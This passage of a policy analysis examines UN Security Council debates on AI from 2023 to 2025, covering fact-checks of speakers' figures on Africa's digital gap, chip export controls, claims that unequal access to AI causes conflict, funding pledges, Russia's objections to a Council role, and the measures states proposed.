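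In 2025, neither Guyana nor Sierra Leone repeated its support for a global fund, although Kabba quoted from the Secretary-General's new report on how to pay for such help. The press summary lists Guyana among the speakers who echoed warnings about inequality, but the UN transcript of Guyana's speech contains none.

Other countries added to the argument in 2025. Pakistan warned of "new forms of dependency" and said that AI must not become a tool of coercion. Yemen's vice-president said that foreign control of AI could threaten a fragile country's stability. Nepal said it was constrained by poor infrastructure, a lack of skills, weak institutions and reliance on foreign platforms, according to the United Nations transcript of the last sitting. Türkiye said that developing countries needed training to take a full part in negotiating the rules on military AI.

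### Are Algeria's figures right?

Attaf supported his case with three sets of figures.

| Attaf's claim | How it compares with other data |
|---|---|
| Internet coverage is 38 per cent in Africa and above 68 per cent worldwide | Matches 2024 estimates of internet use by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Its 2025 estimates were 36 and 74 per cent. |
| Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of the capacity to store and process data | The population share is right, and industry estimates of data-centre capacity are usually 1 per cent or a little less. |
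| Only 10 of the African Union's 55 members have the necessary rules on information technology | Depends on what counts as necessary. More than 30 have a data protection law. |

The ITU revised its earlier estimates in 2025, so the lower African figure doesn't mean people went offline. But the world average was higher than Attaf said, which makes the gap wider. His 38 per cent also leaves out Algeria itself, because the ITU counts Algeria, Egypt, Somalia and several other African countries among the Arab states. A figure for the whole continent would be several points higher.

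Attaf also used the word "coverage" for a figure that measures use. Most Africans who are offline live within range of a mobile broadband signal. Russia had given a better explanation in 2023, when Dmitry Polyanskiy told the Council that a smartphone cost more than 40 per cent of an average monthly income in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. He added that Africans paid over three times the world average for mobile data. Attaf wanted investment in digital infrastructure, which would help, but building more masts would not make phones affordable.

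The gap in computing power for AI is probably wider than his figures suggest, because many ordinary data centres have few of the specialised chips that AI needs. In 2025 researchers at Oxford University found AI data centres in only 32 countries. That year Cassava Technologies, an African company, planned to install about 12,000 of Nvidia's AI chips across five African countries. Elon Musk's company xAI already had roughly 200,000 at one site in Memphis.

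### Chips, sanctions and the "small yard"

China made much the same complaint at all three meetings. In 2023 its ambassador said that certain developed countries were forming exclusive clubs and "maliciously" obstructing the technological development of others. In 2024 Fu Cong attacked "small enclaves with high walls", and in 2025 Ma Zhaoxu rejected "high fences around a small yard". These two phrases are almost certainly different translations of one Chinese expression. Ma also accused unnamed governments of "overstretching the concept of national security".

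The phrase comes from American policy. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, described the aim as a "small yard" of critical technologies behind a "high fence", with ordinary trade continuing outside it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It argued that China could use them to build better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to carry out surveillance. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted exports of chipmaking equipment.

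None of these three governments defended the controls in the Council, but there is evidence for their concern. Researchers at Georgetown University studied public purchasing records of the Chinese armed forces in 2022 and found that American companies had designed nearly all the AI chips they could identify. The same chip can train a model for a hospital or for a missile, so sellers can't easily supply only civilian users.

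China said the restrictions particularly harmed developing countries. The best example for this claim would have been a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which limited exports of AI chips to most of the world, including Africa, and exempted only 18 allies and partners. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main requirements took effect. The remaining controls affect China and Russia most, and neither is typical of the countries that lack access to AI.

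Both sides have since weakened their own arguments. Two weeks after Ma's speech, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that the electronics industry needs, citing national security. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, China suspended the controls for a year. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China one of its more powerful chips if the American government received 25 per cent of the revenue, a condition that would not reduce any military danger the chip posed.

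Russia's example was the American blacklisting of the facial-recognition company NtechLab. Nebenzia presented the listing as a way of getting rid of competitors. The United States had listed NtechLab on human rights grounds, because the Russian authorities were using facial recognition against peaceful protesters. The European Union sanctioned the company on similar grounds in 2023. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of a man whom police had arrested in the Moscow metro, apparently with the help of facial recognition, after a peaceful one-man protest. Blinken had raised the same kind of abuse earlier in the meeting. Nebenzia also cited NtechLab's success in an international competition, which shows that its software works well, but the software's effectiveness was part of the American objection.

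There is also a military case for wider controls on Russia. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems, most of them recovered in Ukraine, and found at least 450 foreign-made components. Controls had evidently not kept those parts out, but unrestricted sales are unlikely to have made Ukraine safer.

China and Russia said little about how export controls could cause a war. Fu spoke mainly of damage to markets and supply chains. The best historical example of controls leading to war is the American oil embargo of 1941, which helped persuade Japan's leaders to attack before their fuel ran out. Chips are different from oil because a country that can't buy the best ones can still use older ones or make its own. But if a government came to believe that AI would decide the balance of power and that it was about to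 be shut out for good, it might reason as Japan did.

### Does unequal access lead to conflict?

António Guterres told the Council in 2024 that a world of AI "haves and have-nots" would be permanently unstable. Fei-Fei Li also called equal access a matter of global stability. Neither explained how unequal access would cause instability, but several governments gave at least a partial explanation.

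Russia's explanation in 2025 was about jobs. Its representative said that, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), AI could take over nearly 40 per cent of jobs worldwide by replacing or supplementing human labour. Rich countries would gain more, he said, and the growing imbalance could lead to social tensions and new conflicts. Nepal also expected automation to displace workers and cause unrest. But the IMF's 2024 estimate was of jobs *exposed* to AI, including many in which workers might become more productive. The IMF put exposure at about 60 per cent in advanced economies and 26 per cent in low-income countries. Unrest over lost jobs might therefore start in rich countries. A poor country could still suffer if it relied on work that AI does cheaply, such as answering calls from customers abroad.

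Sierra Leone argued that slow development is a root cause of conflict, so a technology that widens the development gap will make conflict more likely. The first claim has strong support. Two well-known studies, by James Fearon and David Laitin in 2003 and by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler in 2004, found that civil wars are much more common in poor countries. Neither found that income inequality within a country made civil war more likely, but in 2011 Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues found a higher risk where wealth gaps between ethnic groups were large.

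These studies compare countries or groups within them, whereas the Council was mostly discussing the gap between rich and poor countries. If AI made Sierra Leone somewhat richer and the United States much richer, the gap would grow, but the research gives little reason to expect a war in Sierra Leone. The danger would be greater if AI made poor countries poorer, or if its benefits within a country went mainly to one group. Benefits could easily be divided that way because, as Yejin Choi told the Council, today's models work much better in some languages than in others. None of the African members made this argument, although the evidence for it is better than the evidence for the one they did make.

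Wider access doesn't always bring peace either. In 2013 Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found that African areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to have organised violence, probably because phones helped armed groups to coordinate. Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found the opposite in Iraq, where insurgent attacks fell after new phone masts went up, perhaps because residents could inform on insurgents more safely. AI could have either effect, depending on who uses it first and for what.

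Kabba's historical example suggests that inequality can also lead to war through conquest. Gunpowder was many centuries old by the period he described, but European armies then had modern rifles and machine guns. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led force killed about 10,000 Sudanese and lost fewer than 50 men. Two years earlier, Ethiopia had defeated an Italian army at Adwa, partly with modern rifles it had bought abroad. This history is a good argument that a large gap in military technology can invite attack, but it supports wider access to weapons. The African members asked instead for schools, data centres and laws, and wanted tighter rules on military AI.

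Guterres said at both later meetings that AI's demand for critical minerals, energy and water was creating tension. The African members did not mention this possible cause of conflict. UN experts reported in 2024 that the M23 rebels in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo were earning at least $800,000 a month by taxing coltan, an ore used in making electronics. AI accounts for only part of the demand for coltan, along with phones, cars and many other products. Still, the money can be traced to an armed group, which is more direct evidence than there is for the general link between unequal access and war.

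### What the promises have delivered

At the December 2024 meeting, the United States, Russia and China all spoke favourably of General Assembly resolution 78/311, which China had introduced and the Assembly had adopted by consensus on 1 July. It encourages governments to help developing countries build skills, infrastructure and institutions for AI. Pakistan later called it a landmark and the first "blueprint" for such help agreed by all UN members. But the resolution isn't binding and doesn't commit anyone to a specific sum of money. It also covers only non-military AI, which makes it an odd basis for an argument about security.

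The Global Digital Compact then asked the Secretary-General to propose ways to raise voluntary funding. Guterres did so in a July 2025 report (A/79/966), and that September he urged Council members to support its proposals. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he was still calling for a global fund, with a target of $3 billion. The target is just over 1 per cent of the $250 billion that, according to Nebenzia, the big technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure by 2025.

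Governments and companies have announced several other schemes, though some of the sums are only targets.

| Scheme | Announced | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department and eight American companies | September 2024 | More than $100 million | Computing, training and local data for developing countries |
| British research funding | Described to the Council in December 2024 | £58 million | AI research in six African countries |
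| Current AI, led by France | February 2025 | $400 million at first | AI in the public interest, in any country |
| Africa AI Fund | April 2025 | $60 billion sought | Infrastructure, companies and skills in Africa |
| United Arab Emirates | November 2025 | $1 billion | AI projects and infrastructure in Africa |

Only the British money was described to the Council as already donated. James Kariuki said more would follow in 2025, but in February of that year Britain announced a large cut to its aid budget, and David Lammy did not mention any such funding when he spoke in September. The Trump administration also moved away from aid, closing the US Agency for International Development in 2025 and offering exports of American AI instead.

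China has mostly offered training. In September 2024 it promised ten AI workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. It held the first in Shanghai that month and another in Beijing the following May, each with participants from around 40 countries. Ma then promised the Council 200 programmes on AI and the digital economy, without giving a deadline. The courses can help officials write better laws and decide what to buy, but they don't supply computing power. In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju that autumn. The organization could give developing countries more of a say, but it might also leave them more dependent on China, which would design and host it.

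Free models from Chinese companies may have done more for access than any of these schemes. No foreign company can switch off an open-weight model that a government runs on its own computers, which addresses part of Algeria's concern about sovereignty. But the government still needs chips and reliable power. Mozambique listed electricity among the unequal resources in 2023, and about 600 million Africans still live without it.

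## Should the Council deal with AI at all, and what was it asked to do?

Most governments that addressed the question wanted the Security Council to keep discussing AI. Russia opposed this at all three meetings. Its argument is strong against the Council writing general rules for AI, but weak against the Council dealing with AI in wars and peacekeeping missions already on its agenda. In September 2025, speakers asked the Council for measures ranging from regular briefings to sanctions, but the Council adopted no text at that debate or at the December 2024 meeting. Guyana's was probably the easiest substantial request to grant, because it asked for terms on AI in peacekeeping mandates, which members already vote on.

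### Russia's objection

In July 2023 Dmitry Polyanskiy mainly argued that the discussion was premature. According to the United Nations record, he said the British concept note gave no concrete reason to connect AI with peace and security, "at least not yet", and merely listed trends that could apply to any field. He wanted experts to establish the risks before governments discussed responses, and thought the Council would duplicate work under way elsewhere.

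By December 2024 Russia's main argument had changed. According to the Council's record, Vasily Nebenzia told members that it would be wrong to confine AI to the Council because it was a global issue. He added that the Summit of the Future, which had adopted the Global Digital Compact three months earlier, had outlined how the UN would handle AI and had given the Council no part in it.

In September 2025, Russia made its fullest case against the Council dealing with AI. According to the UN transcript, its representative could not see how a "generic topic" like AI fitted the Council's mandate. The representative also said that the Council had only fifteen members, with a "clear and unnatural overrepresentation of Western states" that might use it to protect their technological lead. Russia wanted a new UN body on cybersecurity to deal with AI-assisted cyberattacks. It wanted military AI left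 to the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva and the UN Disarmament Commission, which makes recommendations to the General Assembly.

The argument about the mandate is only partly right. Article 39 of the UN Charter lets the Council decide what threatens the peace, and the Council has used this power several times to make general rules for every state. For example, resolution 1373 of 2001 required governments to make financing terrorism a crime, and resolution 1540 of 2004, which Russia co-sponsored, required them to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. But AI is a much broader subject than either of these. Most of its uses have nothing to do with war, and the Council has neither the expertise nor an obvious reason to regulate software that analyzes medical scans.

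Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, member states agree that the Council acts on their behalf in matters of peace and security, so there is a legal answer to the complaint that fifteen states cannot speak for all. In practice, though, rules on AI would still depend on cooperation from many governments and companies that had no part in writing them.

Russia is right that Western states hold a disproportionate share of Council seats. The UN's Western group, counting the United States, has 29 of the 193 UN members, or 15 per cent, but always holds five of the Council's fifteen seats. Western states cannot use those seats to impose a resolution on Russia, however, because Russia can veto it. Russia's complaint is more persuasive about meetings, which no member can veto. The United States and South Korea chose the questions for the two later meetings, and all four AI researchers who spoke at them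 worked at North American institutions.

Sending the subject to other bodies would leave gaps. The panel and dialogue promised at the Summit of the Future cover only non-military AI. In the Geneva group, Russia can block agreement just as it can in the Council. Article 26 of the Charter also makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, though the Council has hardly ever tried to do so.

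Russia had also accepted some Council involvement in science. On 21 October 2024, two months before Nebenzia's speech, all fifteen members agreed on a presidential statement, S/PRST/2024/6, after a briefing organised by Switzerland. Switzerland later told members that the statement expressed the Council's determination to take more systematic account of scientific advances that could affect peace and security. It is hard to see how the Council could do this and leave out AI. Still, the statement doesn't quite contradict Nebenzia, since a government can want to hear about science without wanting the Council to make policy on it.

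### Other doubts about the forum

Brazil made a better version of the objection in 2023. According to the United Nations record, its ambassador said it was premature to see AI mainly as a matter of peace and security, because developers had built it mostly for civilian use and its largest effects would probably be peaceful. He warned against "securitizing" AI, which means treating a subject chiefly as a threat. Governments that do so may restrict useful technology and leave decisions to a few powerful states. He preferred that long-term discussion take place in the General Assembly, but wanted the Council to be ready to respond to incidents involving AI.

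Ghana agreed in 2023 that the wider membership should develop the principles for governing AI, though it supported further Council work on technology in peacekeeping. Unlike Russia, Brazil and Ghana did not doubt that AI could affect peace.

In 2025 India said that governments should settle arms control questions in inclusive forums, and mentioned the Disarmament Commission and the General Assembly, according to the United Nations transcript of the second sitting. India had a particular reason to distrust the Council on this subject, because Pakistan held a seat there and had used its speech the day before to accuse India of using autonomous munitions.

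Some states friendly to Russia did not share its objection. Belarus warmly welcomed the decision to hold the debate in the Council, and Venezuela said the Council had an essential role in keeping AI from becoming an instrument of "hegemony or aggression".

### What China wanted from the Council

Russia said that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI, but China never did. In 2023 Zhang Jun suggested that the Council study how AI affects conflicts and take measures to "enrich the toolkit of the United Nations for peace". He also said that an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies, which China hosted in 2021, had first brought AI to the Council's attention.

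In December 2024 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to the Security Council's record, but he named no task for the Council. He may have wanted to avoid supporting US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who had just asked members to help enforce international norms. One short speech is weak evidence that China had changed its position.

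Ma Zhaoxu was much more positive in September 2025. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the Council had an indispensable role in advancing AI governance and managing "non-traditional security risks". In Chinese diplomacy, "non-traditional security" usually covers terrorism, organised crime, epidemics and other dangers that do not come from a rival army. Ma supported Council work on using AI in peacekeeping and peacebuilding, and wanted the Council to pay attention to the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals.

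Neither task would restrict China's armed forces. On military AI, Ma asked all countries, and major ones in particular, to be prudent, but he did not ask the Council to act. He wanted governments to develop rules for AI by broad consensus, with the UN as a whole playing the central role. The Council's "indispensable" role is therefore fairly modest. Still, his position would make it awkward for China to object if another member proposed a text on terrorism or peacekeeping that mentioned AI.

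### How supporters of a Council role replied

Several members argued for a Council role that would avoid most of Russia's objections, though nobody at the meetings answered those objections point by point. Slovenia said in 2024 that the Council's responsibility for peace and security required it to address the risks of AI, and that its work would complement the General Assembly's. In 2025 Slovenia's president said that AI's effect on peace and security "by its very nature" required Council action.

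Switzerland had described a similar division of labour in 2023. It wanted the General Assembly's work on the legal framework to guide the Council, while the Council watched for threats and encouraged UN missions to use AI responsibly. In 2024, according to the Security Council record, Switzerland added that countries leading the development of AI sat on the Council and had a special responsibility.

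In the Swiss argument, the Council's membership, which Russia criticized as unrepresentative, is a reason for it to deal with AI. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, are both permanent members. An agreement they both supported would change more than a General Assembly vote that either ignored, but either could also veto an agreement in the Council.

France said in 2025 that the Council had a specific role and should provide "added value on issues within its mandate", such as conflict prevention, peacekeeping and peacebuilding. This position is the most convincing reply to Russia because it leaves general rules to other bodies. It also has precedents. Ecuador pointed out in 2023 that resolution 2518 of 2020 and a 2021 presidential statement already supported using new technology to help peacekeepers, and Russia had agreed to both.

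Many states outside the Council went further in 2025. Estonia said the Council had to recognise AI as "integral to its core mandate", and Burundi said it had "full legitimacy" to address the subject, according to the United Nations transcript. Singapore wanted the Council and the General Assembly to work as partners. These states had no vote in the Council, but their support counts against the claim that only a small group of Western states wanted the Council involved.

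### What states asked for

Speakers in 2025 rarely said what kind of decision their proposals would need. The table roughly classifies the proposals by that decision, starting with habits, which need only members or presidencies willing to keep them up.

| Request | Made by | What it would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Regular briefings on AI by the Secretary-General | Slovenia | Habit |
| Regular exchanges of experience and good practice | Singapore | Habit |
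| Technical and legal discussions of specific risks | Mexico | Habit |
| Practical guides on AI in conflicts | Portugal | Presidential statement |
| Guidelines for AI in peacekeeping and security operations | Somalia | Presidential statement |
| An international group of experts on AI risks to peace | Burundi | Presidential statement |
| Standards for independent audits of AI systems | Panama | Presidential statement to support them; resolution to require them |
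| Terms on AI in peacekeeping mandates | Guyana, Burundi | Resolution, when a mandate comes up for renewal |
| Rules for AI in armed conflict, with enforcement | Poland | Resolution |
| A measure modelled on resolution 1540 | Morocco | Resolution |
| Sanctions on people who misuse AI to threaten peace | Lithuania | Resolution |

Any Council presidency could invite the Secretary-General to brief members on AI, as Slovenia wanted. Such briefings would be hard to sustain, because the next presidency may prefer another subject. Slovenia also wanted members to raise AI when they discussed the protection of civilians, humanitarian aid and UN staff. That might be more useful than another general debate, since members would be discussing a particular war and could ask what a particular army or mission was doing.

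In 2023 Yi Zeng, one of that year's briefers, suggested a Council working group on AI, arguing that experts would agree more easily than diplomats. A formal group would need wide support, but interested members could start an informal one. Some members started one on climate change in 2020, when Russia would not have accepted a formal body.

Portugal's guides would help mission staff decide, for example, how far to trust a computer-generated warning. The Council has few staff for such work, so it would have to ask the UN Secretariat to write the guides. Somalia wanted its guidelines to cover biased algorithms, privacy and vulnerable groups, according to the UN transcript. Somalia has hosted international forces for many years, so a mission's software could monitor Somali citizens.

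Burundi's proposed group of experts would fill a gap, because the UN's new Scientific Panel cannot assess military AI. Governments would still have to decide how much to tell the group about their weapons.

Panama's proposal would be harder to carry out. An auditor needs access to a company's models, its test results and preferably its staff. When the Council deals with nuclear programmes, it relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but no international agency inspects AI companies. The Council could easily endorse independent audits, but somebody else would have to organise the auditors and persuade American and Chinese companies to give them access.

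The Maldives made a narrower suggestion, asking governments generally for "battlefield black boxes" to help check that armies obey the law. Such a device could record what a weapon's sensors detected, what its software recommended and what the operator did, much like an aircraft's flight recorder. An army might refuse to hand over the recordings, but investigators would at least know which ones to request.

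Guyana argued that including AI and ethics in peacekeeping mandates would make missions' use of the technology more transparent and accountable. A mandate is the part of a resolution that sets out a mission's tasks, and the Council usually renews it every year. Without negotiating separately on AI or settling how the world should govern it, members could add a paragraph requiring a mission to list its AI tools, have a person check any alert before acting on it, and report mistakes.

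The Council has introduced other subjects this way, including disinformation against peacekeepers. But mandates already contain long lists of tasks, which diplomats compare to overdecorated Christmas trees. A mission short of money and staff may ignore one more paragraph, so Guyana also wanted training for peacekeepers.

Poland's president said the Council could lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflicts and "enforce standards limiting its use against humans". This would be the Council's most ambitious task, but its voting rules make it almost impossible. The five permanent members have some of the most advanced armed forces, and each could veto a rule that restricted its own weapons. Poland saw Russia as its main threat, but Russia could block both the rules and any attempt to enforce them against itself.

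The United States would be a second obstacle, since it rejected control of AI by any international body. The same two countries would also be likely to veto Guatemala's proposal for red lines on dangerous AI.

**Terrorists and sanctions.** Morocco's proposal has better political prospects because it would apply to AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups, which permanent members find easier to restrict than themselves. Resolution 1540 passed unanimously, although Pakistan, then an elected member, was uneasy about the Council making laws for every state. A more serious problem is that AI models are easy to copy.

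Lithuania's proposed sanctions would probably freeze the assets or restrict the travel of people who used AI to threaten peace. The Council may not need a new category for this. Since 2018, for example, people who incite violence in the Central African Republic have been liable to sanctions whether or not they use AI, and punishing the act would usually be simpler than proving which software someone used.

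Liechtenstein pointed to another of the Council's existing powers, referring situations to the International Criminal Court. It offered members a report on how the court's founding treaty applies to cyber warfare. The Council has made only two referrals, on Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. Russia and China vetoed a proposed referral of Syria in 2014.

### What followed in the Council

Blinken's meeting ended right after the last speaker, Japan, and the Council's record shows no vote or agreed statement. Korea had announced in advance that its debate would produce no text. The presidential statement of October 2024 therefore remained the closest thing to an agreed Council position on AI, though it dealt with science in general.

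Five of the states that asked for action, Algeria, Guyana, Korea, Sierra Leone and Slovenia, left the Council at the end of 2025, three months after the debate. After that, Guyana could no longer propose AI language for a peacekeeping mandate from inside the negotiations, and Slovenia could no longer use a Council presidency to invite the Secretary-General. Panama and Somalia remained members for another year.

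Latvia, which was about to join the Council, promised during the debate to continue Korea's work and treat AI as an urgent matter of peace and security, according to the United Nations transcript. It seems to have kept that promise at least in part, since the Council discussed conflict resolution in an age of AI and drones in November 2026, when the alphabetical rotation gave Latvia the presidency.

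France had held its meeting two months earlier, almost exactly a year after the Korean debate. Its subject, the safety of increasingly capable AI, was much more specific than those of 2023, 2024 or 2025. The Council now discusses AI about once a year. This falls short of the regular briefings Slovenia wanted, because nobody has to report on what has happened since the last meeting.

Future members may keep up the interest in AI. Kyrgyzstan told the Council in 2025 that it was a candidate for a seat in 2027 and 2028 and promised to work on peaceful uses of AI. Australia mentioned its campaign for a later term. A speech on AI is also an easy way for candidates to appear forward-looking, so such promises are weaker evidence of interest than a draft text would be.

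### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Russia, China, France, Pakistan and many others welcomed the two bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025. Guyana called them "good entry points" for the Council's own work. Russia saw them as a place for discussions based on state sovereignty, and so as part of an alternative to the Council.

The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. They are supposed to produce a yearly summary of research that is useful to governments but doesn't tell them which policies to adopt. The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and others. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027, with a summary by the co-chairs after each.

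The panel was created with unanimous support, but in February 2026 the United States and Paraguay voted against its list of members. The panel kept working, and its prompt brief on the Hugging Face break-in was a good start. A body that can explain an incident so quickly could be very useful to the Council, whose members otherwise depend on their own intelligence services or on the companies involved.

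But these bodies can't replace the Council. Many states wanted the Council involved because of military AI, which neither body may deal with. Neither can give orders, which is part of their appeal to a state that wants to avoid binding rules. The panel would be most useful to the Council by supplying evidence, and the briefings Slovenia proposed would have been an obvious occasion for that.

### Do such debates achieve anything?

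The Council's debates may not achieve much by themselves. The Center on International Cooperation doubts that the permanent members could agree on a standing body for AI, and the Stimson Center noted that the United States had reversed its position. A new government can drop a generous proposal, such as Blinken's, that its predecessor made only a year earlier.

The case for Council meetings on AI is that they make governments work out a position and state it publicly. In December 2024, for example, China and the United States entered their presidents' understanding about nuclear weapons into the Council's record. The meetings also give small states a hearing they would not get in talks between the great powers. However, governments could get most of these benefits from a debate in the General Assembly.

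Earlier Council debates on new subjects have had very different results. In January 2000 the United States held a meeting on HIV/AIDS, the Council's first on a health issue. Six months later members adopted resolution 1308, which dealt largely with training and testing peacekeepers. It succeeded partly because members asked for a few practical measures in missions the Council already ran.

Climate change took much longer. Britain chaired the first debate in 2007, and Russia, China and many developing countries questioned whether the Council was the right forum, using much the same arguments that Russia later made about AI. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a general resolution on climate and security with 113 co-sponsors. Twelve members voted in favour, India voted against, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

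By then, however, the Council had mentioned the effects of climate change in resolutions on particular places, including the Lake Chad region and Somalia, and had asked some missions to take them into account. Russia had accepted, or at least not vetoed, much of this language. AI is a similarly broad subject and Russia has raised similar objections to it, so Russia would probably veto a general resolution on AI too. But a paragraph about software in the mandate of one peacekeeping mission might pass.
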